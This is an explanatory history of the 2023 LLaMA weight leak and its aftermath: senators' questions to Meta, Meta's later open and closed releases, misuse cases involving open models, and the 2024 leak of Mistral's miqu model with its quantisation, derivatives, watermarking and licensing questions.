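Touvron and colleagues had described LLaMA's training data in their paper but had not published the data. On 17 April, a group led by the company Together announced RedPajama, a project to recreate it. The project's partners included two Stanford research groups, one of which had produced Alpaca. The partners released a dataset of more than 1.2 trillion tokens from the same kinds of sources. Willison (2023) saw the number of projects already using LLaMA despite its licence as a sign of strong demand for an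 openly licensed alternative.

Together planned to use the data to train models like LLaMA that anyone could use commercially. *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (Together, 2023) gives several reasons for copying LLaMA's recipe, including that LLaMA's weights were "readily available for comparison". Training was under way on 3,072 processors with support from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's computing facility. At 440 billion tokens, about 40% of the way through the run, the 7B model scored 0.416 on HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, compared with 0.465 for LLaMA-7B. The 7B model used another model's design because the run was meant to test the data.

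OpenLLaMA, a separate project, released a first 7B model in early May. Willison reported that its developers had trained it on 200 billion tokens of RedPajama data and promised to reach a trillion. By mid-2023, OpenLLaMA came in 3B, 7B and 13B versions. The *llama.cpp* README called it a "drop-in replacement" for Meta's weights, meaning software written for LLaMA could load it without changes.

OpenLLaMA's developers copied Meta's design and approximated its training data, but they trained the weights themselves, so even a valid copyright in LLaMA's weights would have given Meta no claim against them. If takedowns had removed every copy of LLaMA-7B, a similar model would still have been online under a licence that allowed commercial use.

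Those releases only partly replaced LLaMA, since they had no equivalent of its 33B and 65B models. The gap mattered much less after Meta released Llama 2 in July. The RedPajama project continued, and *RedPajama* (2024) describes a second, web-only dataset that brought the total to more than 100 trillion tokens.

### llama.cpp in 2026

llama.cpp outlasted the model it was named after. It replaced its file format again in August 2023 and added support for many other model families, including Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Popular programs for running models at home, such as Ollama and LM Studio, use it for the underlying calculations. By May 2026, it had more than 109,000 stars on GitHub.

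On 20 February 2026, Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, which had received Meta's first known LLaMA takedown request three years earlier. Willison (2026) wrote that it was "hard to overstate" Gerganov's impact on local models. In a comment Willison quoted that March, Gerganov said that local models often worked badly with coding agents because different groups had developed each part of the software between the user's request and the result, and faults could appear anywhere in it.

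## The senators' letter and Meta's later release policy

Three months after the leak, two US senators asked Meta whether it had assessed the risk that LLaMA would leak. Meta does not appear to have published an answer. Six weeks after their letter, it released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

### The letter of 6 June 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), of which they were the senior members. They had recently held a hearing on AI with witnesses including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, according to Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023).

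The senators' main complaint was that Meta should have expected the leak. LLaMA had appeared on BitTorrent "regrettably, but predictably", they wrote, and Meta seemed not to have done any meaningful risk assessment beforehand. This criticism was fair, because Meta had sent complete copies to an undisclosed number of people, using links that worked for anyone who had them. But the senators exaggerated when they called the release "unrestrained and permissive", since Meta had required an application and banned commercial use.

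The senators accepted some of the arguments for open models. They agreed that access to a full model allows research that is harder to do on a closed one, and that outsiders can find and fix vulnerabilities. They also worried that a few large companies could dominate AI if every model were closed.

The senators objected to releasing LLaMA because nobody could correct it afterwards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it when people abuse it, whereas LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors". They limited this argument to "this stage of technology's development" and acknowledged that criminals had misused ChatGPT too.

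To show that LLaMA lacked safeguards, the senators compared its response with ChatGPT's when each was asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused, they wrote, but LLaMA produced the note, and also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They did not explain how the test was run or which version of LLaMA it used. The original LLaMA was not trained to follow instructions, so the tester may have used a fine-tuned version or worded the request differently.

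The comparison still helps describe what Meta released. But training LLaMA to refuse such requests would not have solved the senators' problem, because anyone with the weights could have undone that training.

The senators gave little evidence of actual harm. They cited people using LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, a dating app. They also said Stanford had taken down Alpaca, but the university had closed only the online demonstration and had since published a way to rebuild the model.

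### The nine questions

The senators asked for answers by 15 June, nine days later. Some of the information has become public since, mostly for other reasons.

| Question | Subject | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk assessments, safeguards and the number of researchers approved | Meta disclosed more than 100,000 requests but not how many it approved |
| 2 | Steps to limit the damage, including any DMCA notices | GitHub published one notice, and Hugging Face described another request |
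| 3 | Training to prevent abuse | Meta's model card disclosed that LLaMA had no training on human feedback |
| 4 | Changes in policy after the leak | Meta offered Llama 2 much more widely in July 2023 |
| 5 | Alternatives, such as an API or a restricted environment run by Meta | No specific answer is known |
| 6 | When Meta would keep a model from the public | By 2026, Meta had a framework with thresholds for release |
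| 7 | How Meta evaluates risks before a release | Meta publishes some test results with its models |
| 8 | Whether Meta trained LLaMA on its users' data | Touvron and colleagues listed only publicly available sources |
| 9 | When Meta uses personal data for AI research | Meta later trained Llama 4 on public Facebook and Instagram posts, among other data |

In question 2, the senators also asked how Meta had tracked LLaMA's distribution and "end use". Meta could search for public copies, but it could not see what people did with the model on their own computers. GitHub had published the notice about llama-dl 11 weeks before the senators asked for such documents. The notices could be used as evidence that Meta had tried to contain the leak, but if the senators' account of open models was right, the notices could not have kept LLaMA from criminals.

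### Meta's response and the force of the letter

Meta was not legally required to reply to the letter. Congressional committees can compel evidence with a subpoena, but Blumenthal and Hawley only asked for answers.

A letter from the two parties' senior members on a subcommittee still carries political weight. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told VentureBeat that this one came with an implied "or else." He expected lawmakers to put similar pressure on companies that hosted open models, which would regulate those models without a new law.

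Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but that week he told Meta's staff that the company remained committed to an "open science-based approach". Meta may have answered the senators privately, but no published reply is known. The senators do not appear to have followed up with a subpoena.

The letter did not visibly slow Meta down either. A week later, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* cited a report in the technology publication The Information that Meta was working on a commercial version of the next LLaMA. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body, but the proposal did not become law.

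### Objections from open-source developers

Several people who worked on open models suspected that commercial rivals were behind the letter. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, compared Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, to the Microsoft that once attacked Linux. Neither offered evidence of coordination. The senators had also warned about dominant companies, which makes them unlikely allies of OpenAI.

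Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but did not consider its release "an unacceptable risk". His first reason was that LLaMA was much smaller than the largest commercial models and not dramatically larger than open ones such as EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

Parameter count was a poor guide to capability, as the 13B model's results against the much larger GPT-3 had shown. A limit based on it would have missed most of what was new about LLaMA.

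Manning's other, better argument was that withholding LLaMA would have done little to slow the spread of such models. The Technology Innovation Institute, backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had just released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that he considered better than LLaMA. William Falcon asked what the US government could do about a model from another country. These points don't excuse Meta's weak precautions, but they suggest there was a limit to how much harm stronger ones could have prevented.

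Vipul Ved Prakash, chief executive of Together, the company behind RedPajama, said the senators had raised "typical straw-man concerns". Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, predicted that spammers would not use LLaMA "or other LLMs" because they had cheaper ways to write messages. He also compared language models to programming languages, which society does not restrict even though some people use them to write malicious programs.

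The prediction was plausible for bulk spam, where one message can go to millions of people. It was less plausible for the senators' example, a plea for money from someone pretending to be the victim's son. That kind of fraud works better when each message is tailored to its victim, and a language model makes it easy to write thousands of different messages.

Manning also thought it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it. The senators' point about control makes this harder for LLaMA. If someone runs LLaMA at home, no company has logs to search for fraud, so investigators have to start from the victim and may never learn that a language model was involved.

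### Forecasts of harm and the later evidence

People began predicting misuse in the week of the leak. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher quoted by The Verge, told people to expect a lot of personalised spam and phishing. Guzman reported that advocates of open research hoped the leak would instead push developers to build better safeguards.

No major fraud or cyberattack is publicly known to have been traced to the leaked weights. Most of the documented misuse from 2023 was small in scale, like the Tinder conversations and the hate-speech chatbot BasedGPT, which may not have depended on the leak.

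Criminals used language models that summer, but the best-known cases involved models other than LLaMA. In July 2023, the email security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that was advertised on a criminal forum and could write convincing messages for business fraud. SlashNext reported that it was based on GPT-J, a model EleutherAI had released openly in 2021. This supports the senators' view that criminals would use open models, but also Manning's view that LLaMA added less to the danger than the senators feared.

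At the end of that month, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, researchers at Indiana University, described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to promote suspicious websites. Their finding contradicted the prediction about spammers and language models that Prakash had made less than two months earlier.

Yang and Menczer found the network because some accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals, which mention that the writer is an AI language model. The original LLaMA was not trained to refuse requests or identify itself as an AI, so a network that used it would have been much less likely to give itself away. LMSYS had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations, so it might have produced such phrases, but investigators could then have mistaken its output for ChatGPT's.

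The lack of known cases of harm is weak evidence that LLaMA caused none, because ordinary text does not reveal which model wrote it. Even if investigators seized a computer with LLaMA on it, they would have to work out whether the owner had used a leaked copy, a copy from an approved researcher, or a model derived from either.

In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licences prohibited military use. The model's size alone does not show whether the researchers had benefited from the leak, because both the restricted LLaMA and the widely available Llama 2 came in that size.

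Later cases have even less to do with the leak. In 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian influence operation, was running altered versions of Llama 3 on its own servers. Meta had released that model publicly, so the operators did not need a leaked one.

The pessimists were right that people would misuse models with downloadable weights. So far, there is little evidence that LLaMA itself led to the large amounts of spam and phishing they expected, although much of it could have gone unnoticed. The optimists' forecast of rapid technical progress was much more accurate, since hobbyists and university teams improved LLaMA within weeks. Their hope that the leak would force companies to build better safeguards is harder to assess, because companies had many other reasons to work on them.

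### Llama 2 and the NTIA report

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Users no longer had to be researchers, but they still had to accept a licence, which permitted most commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. An acceptable use policy prohibited a range of harmful purposes, so Llama 2 did not meet the usual definition of open source, although Meta called it that.

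Meta also released versions trained for conversation. It used more than 1.4 million human comparisons between pairs of answers to make these models more helpful and safer. This training addressed part of the senators' third question, which was about preventing abuse through training. But Meta published the base models alongside the chat versions, so people who wanted a model without that training did not have to remove it from a chat version.

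Llama 2's terms removed most practical reasons to use a leaked LLaMA, since businesses could get a newer model legally and hobbyists no longer had to look for a magnet link. The main exception was the leaked model with around 33 billion parameters, which had no general-purpose replacement in Llama 2. The new terms also left Meta with much less to gain from pursuing old copies.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 asked for a study of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published its report on 30 July 2024. It recommended against restricting these models for the time being, and advised the government to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

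The NTIA's test was marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. Manning had made a similar argument about LLaMA. The test is sensible, but it can understate the combined effect of a series of releases, because each new model may add little to the one before it. The report came too late to explain the release of Llama 2. It was published a week after Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters.

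### Muse Spark and the return to open weights

Meta's policy became less consistent after it released Llama 4 in April 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that "safety concerns" would require Meta to be "rigorous" in deciding what to open, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. Asked about it on an earnings call, he played down the change and pointed out that Meta had never opened all its models.

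| Date | Model | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers, for non-commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Public, with most commercial use allowed |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Public, with most commercial use allowed |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Public, with most commercial use allowed |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Public, under a standard open-source licence |
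| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Public, with limited commercial terms |

Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Meta Superintelligence Labs division, on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the model's closed release as a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted that Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would also include open models.

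The most likely reasons for the change were commercial. A company cannot easily charge for access to a model that its customers can download, and Jewish World Review's *Zuckerberg AI* reported that Meta had begun to favour proprietary models that it could charge for. Llama had also received a middling response from users, Ars Technica wrote.

Meta's brief closed period ended on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use and modification. Meta had trained Muse Glimmer on the output of a larger model, Muse Spark, a technique called distillation. In 2023, Meta had prohibited researchers from using LLaMA's output in this way. Zuckerberg now defended distillation in general, and ABC News' *Zuckerberg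 manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quoted him on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published with Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg argued that society is safer when many people have powerful AI than when a few institutions control it. For example, if everyone has a model that is good at cybersecurity, defenders can use it to repair their systems. The senators had accepted part of this argument in 2023. But it does not resolve their worry about irreversible releases, because attackers can use a new model immediately, while defenders may need months to fix old software.

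Meta then released the weights of a much larger model on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, more than 12 times the largest LLaMA. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates that it is an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 1,632 GB. Meta advertised that the model could run on two desktop computers with a combined 1,024 GB of memory, which would require a quantised copy.

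Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reported that the model met the thresholds in the company's risk framework, a more developed process than any it had described for LLaMA. In the same announcement, Meta told developers how to fine-tune the model, though fine-tuning can weaken the safety training. The places where Meta offered the weights included Hugging Face, which it had asked to remove LLaMA in March 2023.

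### Whether the leak influenced Meta's decisions

There is no direct public evidence that the leak caused Meta to release Llama 2 openly. The timing fits, since the release came less than five months after the 4chan post. Meta had seen outside developers improve LLaMA for free, and it had learned that approving applications for access one by one did not keep a model private. Both would have been good reasons to stop restricting access.

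But Meta had reasons for releasing Llama 2 that did not depend on the leak. It had shared earlier language models with researchers, and it cited the demand for access to LLaMA when it announced Llama 2. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, considered open models key to the company's commercial success. Free models could attract developers to Meta's technology and weaken rivals that charged for theirs. The leak may have made the decision easier or brought it forward, but Meta could well have released Llama 2 on similar terms anyway.

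Zuckerberg came closest to drawing a lesson about leaks in July 2024, when he rejected closing American models to keep them from China. He argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". He was writing about espionage by states rather than the LLaMA leak, though the leak had shown how little effort copying a model could take.

The case for a link between the leak and Muse Spark is even weaker, because Meta released weights publicly for almost three more years. If the leak had convinced Meta that sharing weights was too dangerous, it would probably have closed its models in 2023, when the leak was recent and senators were asking about it.

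Later accounts have also obscured the original restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, wrote that Meta had launched Llama as an open-weight family in February 2023. Llama did not become open-weight until Llama 2, five months later.

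## The leak of Mistral's miqu model in January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, almost eleven months after the LLaMA leak, an anonymous account uploaded an unreleased model from Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak three days later. He joked about it on the model's page, and there is no public sign that Mistral asked Hugging Face to remove anything.

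### The upload and the guesses about its source

The account, miqudev, called the model "miqu-1-70b". Someone posted a link to it on 4chan the same day, and VentureBeat thought the poster might have been miqudev. In the description on the model's page, *miqu 70b*, miqudev recommended some settings but did not mention a developer or a licence.

One line of the description read "Prompt format: Mistral". A prompt format is the set of markers placed around a user's question in the input to a chat model. The name "miqu" also seemed to hint at Mistral, and Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked on LinkedIn whether it stood for "MIstral QUantized". People who tried the model found that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral had sold through an API since December 2023 without releasing the weights.

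The first two clues were weak. Anyone can train a model to use Mistral's prompt format, and Meta's Llama 2 chat models used nearly the same markers. The uploader could have chosen the name to attract attention.

The similar answers were better evidence, but did not prove the weights came from Mistral. Someone could have trained another model on Mistral Medium's output, as the Stanford team had trained Alpaca on text from an OpenAI model. Smol AI's *Model*, a digest of online discussions, lists this among the theories of the time, along with the theories that miqu was a leaked model or a fine-tuned Llama 2.

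Later research supports this caution by showing that a model can differ more from its parent than a separately trained model does. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how much models differed in their next-token probabilities. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further, differed more from Llama 2 than the original LLaMA did, although Meta had trained LLaMA separately.

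Together, the clues made a connection with Mistral quite likely but could not show who had uploaded the files. Some people suspected Mistral itself because it had released Mixtral, its best open model, by torrent the month before.

### Mensch's confirmation

Mensch confirmed the leak on X on 31 January. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model. He added that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as the company had access to its full computing cluster, and had distributed it "quite openly".

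He also wrote that this training had finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, four months before the leak. Meta had released Llama 2 in July, so Mistral must have done the work in about ten weeks.

Mensch did not call miqu Mistral Medium, though many people took his post to mean that. The software company Second State (2024) told readers of its blog how to run "the legendary Mistral Medium" at home. Miqu and Medium may have been closely related, since their answers were similar and Mistral had introduced Medium as a prototype. But miqu could equally have been an earlier model trained on much of the same data.

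Zhu and colleagues later confirmed the connection with Llama 2 by comparing the models' weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, whose order depends on the random values the weights had before training. Further training changes the units but usually keeps them in the same order. The researchers matched each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, matching units tend to be in the same positions, while matches between unrelated models are in random order.

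The probability of such an orderly match arising by chance was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for miqu and Llama 2 70B, too small for the software to represent. It was 0.571 for Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, two models that Meta trained separately. This is very strong evidence that miqu came from Llama 2, but it does not show that Mistral did the extra training. Outsiders have to rely on Mensch's word for that, and there is little reason to doubt it.

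The researchers used a converted copy of miqu, so a developer could use the same test to recognise altered copies that a search for exact matches would miss. Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, but Zhu and colleagues also developed one that still works after shuffling.

### The benchmark scores

Much of the excitement came from scores that users measured on their own computers.

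| Test | Subject | miqu's reported score |
|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench | Judging emotions in dialogue | 83.5 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across 57 subjects | 74.0% |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | About 61% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 70.4% |
| German data protection exams | Multiple-choice questions for employees | 17 of 18 |

The EQ-Bench score drew the most comment. In a post quoted by TechBriefly (2024), the X user N8 Programs wrote that miqu had beaten every model but GPT-4, including Mistral Medium, even with its weights stored at about 4 bits each. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, another user found that miqu scored just below Mistral Medium.

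This was thin evidence that miqu rivalled GPT-4. Mixtral, which people could already download legally, got every question right on the German exams. miqu also ignored an instruction to reply only "OK" when given information. Its MMLU score was still a clear improvement on LLaMA-65B's 63.4%, so it was a good model for people to run at home. It is weak by current standards. On a later leaderboard, it solved 10.8% of the hardest problems in the MATH collection.

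### Expanding the quantised files

The uploader, miqudev, either did not have the full-precision weights or did not share them. According to *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, another user's page of converted files, miqudev supplied versions at roughly 5, 4 and 2 bits per weight. With 69 billion parameters, the model would need 138 GB at 16 bits and about 43 GB at 5 bits, not counting scaling factors.

These files were ready to run in llama.cpp, but the usual tools for fine-tuning and merging models needed 16-bit weights in Hugging Face's format. The user 152334H made such a copy from the 5-bit file. Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a commercial host's listing, dates the copy to 30 January, the day before Mensch confirmed the leak.

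To expand a quantised file, a program multiplies each stored code by its block's scaling factor. In this invented example, the scaling factor is 0.02:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.137 | 0.131 | 0.058 |
| Stored code | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Expanded weight | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The first two weights were different before quantisation but are identical afterwards. Storing 0.14 with 16 bits does not restore the original 0.137. The expanded file was therefore about three times as large as the 5-bit file but contained no more information. It did allow users to edit the model with standard software.

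Even the conversion was not quite exact. In *miqu-1-70b-sf*, 152334H compared the two versions on a request for flowery prose and reported that the new one "roughly (but not entirely)" matched the original. The answers began with the same words but diverged before the end of the first sentence. Small differences in arithmetic between the two programs could have caused this, because one changed word affects all the words after it.

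Other users then quantised the expanded copy again to suit their own hardware. *miqu 1 70b sf exl2 5.5bpw* lists the perplexity, or prediction error, at several sizes:

| Bits per weight | Perplexity | Increase over 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.26 | – |
| 4.0 | 4.31 | 1% |
| 3.0 | 4.65 | 9% |
| 2.25 | 6.08 | 43% |

The model lost little quality down to about 4 bits and much more below 3. These figures exclude any quality lost when someone first reduced Mistral's model to 5 bits, because only Mistral and perhaps its customers had the original to compare. Judging by other models, that loss was probably small.

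### Models built from miqu

Hugging Face's page for 152334H's copy lists 25 fine-tuned models, 50 merges, 14 quantised versions and 13 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights used alongside a model. The true numbers are probably higher, because the list depends on uploaders declaring which model they started from.

Some people made miqu larger by repeating parts of it. wolfram, in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, described stacking three overlapping sections of the 80-layer model: layers 1–40, 21–60 and 41–80. The result had 120 layers, and its size follows from that:

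69 billion × 120 ÷ 80 = 103.5 billion parameters

This version consisted entirely of miqu's 80 layers, with half of them repeated. A model can behave differently when it processes text through the same layer again, and some users preferred the result. But repeating layers cannot restore the precision that quantisation removed, and it makes the model slower and increases the memory it needs.

Others combined miqu with different models. *miquliz 120b GGUF* alternated blocks of layers from miqu and another 70B model called lzlv. Midnight-Miqu, a model for role-playing and storytelling, blended miqu's weights with those of a model called Midnight Rose, according to Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024). The blending changed the values of the weights but not the number of layers.

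Senku, a fine-tuned version of miqu, scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench according to its maker in *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, slightly above the 83.5 reported for miqu. But in the discussion *Your benchs on 2 more models?*, a user who tested Senku and another derivative found that neither was significantly better than miqu overall. The user found that Senku refused fewer requests, but its writing was drier.

### What the watermark could do

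Mensch has not explained how Mistral marked the file. A developer can watermark a model by shifting many of its weights slightly in a secret pattern, or by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. To trace a leak, the developer has to mark each customer's copy differently and record who received which copy. It can then find the mark in the leaked file and look up the customer.

A watermark lets the developer identify which customer's contract to enforce, and it may make other customers more careful. It does not stop anyone from copying or running the file, and it would not identify which employee had leaked a copy that several colleagues could open.

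Mensch knew within three days that the source was a customer's employee. He may have learned this from the watermark, but the customer could also have told him, or he could have worked it out by elimination if very few customers had the model. He did not name the customer, and Mistral is not known to have sued anyone.

A watermark is useful only if it survives what users do to the model. A mark in the model's text, like the one in the Alpaca demonstration, can depend on the program that chooses each word, which people running a model at home can replace. A mark in the weights is harder to remove, but rounding the weights, known as quantisation, can destroy it. *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a watermark that works at full precision and stays hidden when the model is quantised to 8 bits. It probably wouldn't have helped with miqu, because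 only quantised files leaked.

Secret prompts have done better in some tests. In *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* (2025), researchers planted them in Mistral 7B and transferred them to its instruction-trained version, where all of them worked. The prompts still worked fairly well after the researchers merged the model with another, though less reliably than in similar tests on Llama 2. No public evidence shows whether miqu's watermark survived expansion and merging.

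Developers can also look for signs that one model was derived from another without planting anything in the original. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes a method that uses only a model's answers. It scored 0.60 on the original Mistral 7B, 0.45 on a merged version and 0.10 on an unrelated Llama model. TRAP, an earlier method, scored 0.25 on the original and zero on the merged version.

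*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes another approach, which gives exact statistical results but requires the owner's training data. It also requires either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models. Mistral could use such methods to show that a product came from its model, but not to identify which customer had leaked it unless the customers' copies differed.

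### Mistral's response

Mensch commented on miqudev's page that the uploader "might consider attribution", according to VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. The Decoder took this as a joke and reported that Mistral did not seem to plan to remove the model. The page was still online after Mensch's confirmation.

Hugging Face's *Takedown notices*, a public list of requests it received, supports this account. It includes Meta's request of 6 March 2023 but none from Mistral through early July 2024. Mistral could have made a private request that Hugging Face left off the list, but that would be hard to reconcile with Mensch's public joke.

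There is no public record of Hugging Face removing miqudev's page since then, but it is unclear whether all three original files are still available there. Removing them now would change little. The account safesign, for example, duplicated the whole repository, *miqu 70b*, and the expanded copy had its own page and models derived from it.

Some users wanted Hugging Face to act anyway. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on miqudev's page, one user argued for removing the model out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open models, and warned that tolerating leaks could discourage companies from sharing more. Others promised to upload the model again or put it on a torrent if it disappeared. On 7 February, BarraHome called the model "Stolen from Mistral" in a separate complaint about 152334H's copy, also titled *Ethical issue(s)*, but closed the complaint the same day.

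The warning about discouraging companies was reasonable, because a developer that expects leaks may stop giving its weights to customers. Nothing in Mensch's reaction suggested that Mistral intended to stop.

### The licence position of miqu's users

Mensch's joke did not give anyone permission to use the model. He did not offer a licence or promise not to sue, and Mistral is not known to have released miqu officially. People who downloaded it needed a copyright licence from Mistral only if copyright protects weights, which is doubtful in the United States.

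Unlike Meta, Mistral is based in the EU, so it could have tried to claim the EU's database right, although no court is known to have applied that right to weights. Mistral would also have had to separate its own investment from Meta's, since it had started from Llama 2. Meta's licence for Llama 2 may also have applied to miqu.

A trade secret claim would have been strongest against the employee and weaker against people who downloaded the model later. Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly" would have made it harder to argue that the company had kept it secret.

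152334H, who had converted miqu, added a "NOMERGE" licence, a standard permissive licence rewritten to forbid merging the weights with others. Other users rightly ridiculed this because 152334H did not own the model. Hugging Face counts 50 merges, so few people seem to have taken the ban seriously.

Senku's maker was more careful and gave up rights only to the changes, leaving open who owned the rest. wolfram joked that nobody should use the larger version because it contained leaked weights, then asserted that machine-produced weights could not have a copyright owner. That claim is probably right under US law, but wolfram stated it more confidently than the law justified, especially for users in other countries.

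Hobbyists could mostly ignore these questions, but a company selling a product based on miqu faced a greater risk, because Mistral might recognise the model and the company would be worth suing.

### Why Mistral and Meta responded differently

Mistral had a stronger commercial reason than Meta to suppress its leak. Meta was not selling LLaMA, but Mistral was charging for a model that many users thought was much like miqu. People with suitable hardware could now run miqu for free.

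But Mistral probably lost few sales. Many people running miqu at home would never have bought access to Medium, and businesses had reasons to prefer a current model with support and a clear licence. Mensch also used the leak to promote the company, ending his post by saying that Mistral had made good progress since training the old model and telling readers to "stay tuned".

Takedown notices could also have hurt Mistral's reputation among the developers it wanted to attract. It was known for giving models away and had used torrents itself, so a campaign against copies would have looked awkward. Fortune (2025) reported that the company still tried to present itself as more open than its competitors, even after critics accused it of abandoning open source when it offered closed models through Microsoft in 2024.

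Meta had promised to control access to LLaMA, so ignoring the leak would have undermined its stated policy. As a much larger company than Mistral, it could also expect politicians to ask what it had done. Mistral had made no similar public promise about miqu, and it could hold the customer responsible under their agreement without involving Hugging Face.

Mistral still let customers run private models themselves after the leak. Willison (2025) noted in *Medium is the new large* that Mistral Medium 3 was proprietary but customers could install it on their own systems with four or more graphics processors. An employee with access to those systems could leak the model in much the same way.

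## What takedown notices change once copies exist

A takedown notice goes to whoever controls a particular copy, so its effect depends on where that copy is. The LLaMA weights were on Meta's own server, on public hosts such as Hugging Face, in a torrent and on private disks, while other pages linked to the weights without hosting them. Meta could act without anyone's help only on its own server.

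### Where the copies were

The table counts days from the first torrent on 2 March 2023.

| Place | Who could remove the copy | What happened | What people could still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's server | Meta | Meta disabled the shared download link about two hours after Presser publicised it | The torrent |
| Public host | The host or the uploader | Meta wrote to Hugging Face after three to four days | The torrent, Presser's Cloudflare mirror and later uploads |
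| Page with a link | GitHub or Presser | Meta's contractor wrote to GitHub after 18 days, and llama-dl later came back | The torrent and the mirror |
| Torrent | Each person sharing it, for their own copy only | No known removal | All four models, as long as people shared them |
| Private disk | The owner | No known removal | Nothing, unless the owner shared the files |

The two-hour figure slightly overstates how quickly Meta responded, because the torrent had probably exposed the link more than two days earlier. Meta caused most of the 18-day delay, since GitHub acted within about a day. If Meta had written to GitHub on 5 March, when it closed the download link, llama-dl would have been offline when llama.cpp and Alpaca appeared the following week. Newcomers would have had to use the torrent, which was slower but worked.

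Strangers cannot download the weights from a private disk, but its owner can use it to resupply every other place in the table. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, someone could send the 7B model to a new host in about an hour and a half, and the 65B model in under 15 hours. A host can delete its own copy but not the one the uploader kept.

### LLaMA copies that stayed on Hugging Face

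Delangue's warning in March 2023 did not keep LLaMA off Hugging Face for long. On 27 March, three weeks after Meta's request, the user jeffwan published a converted copy of the 7B model. The commercial host Featherless still listed that copy in June 2026 (*jeffwan/llama-7b-hf*, 2023).

By the summer of 2023, Hugging Face was a standard place to get the weights. *LLaMA-model* (2023), the setup guide for text-generation-webui, a popular program for chatting with a model at home, lists four Hugging Face repositories, one for each size of LLaMA. It marks direct download as "recommended" and gives a torrent as the alternative. The recommendation dates from 17 July, more than four months after Meta's request and a day before Llama 2 came out. The guide also has instructions for readers who wanted to convert the weights themselves, which it describes as the ones "that you, a fellow academic, downloaded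 using Meta's official link".

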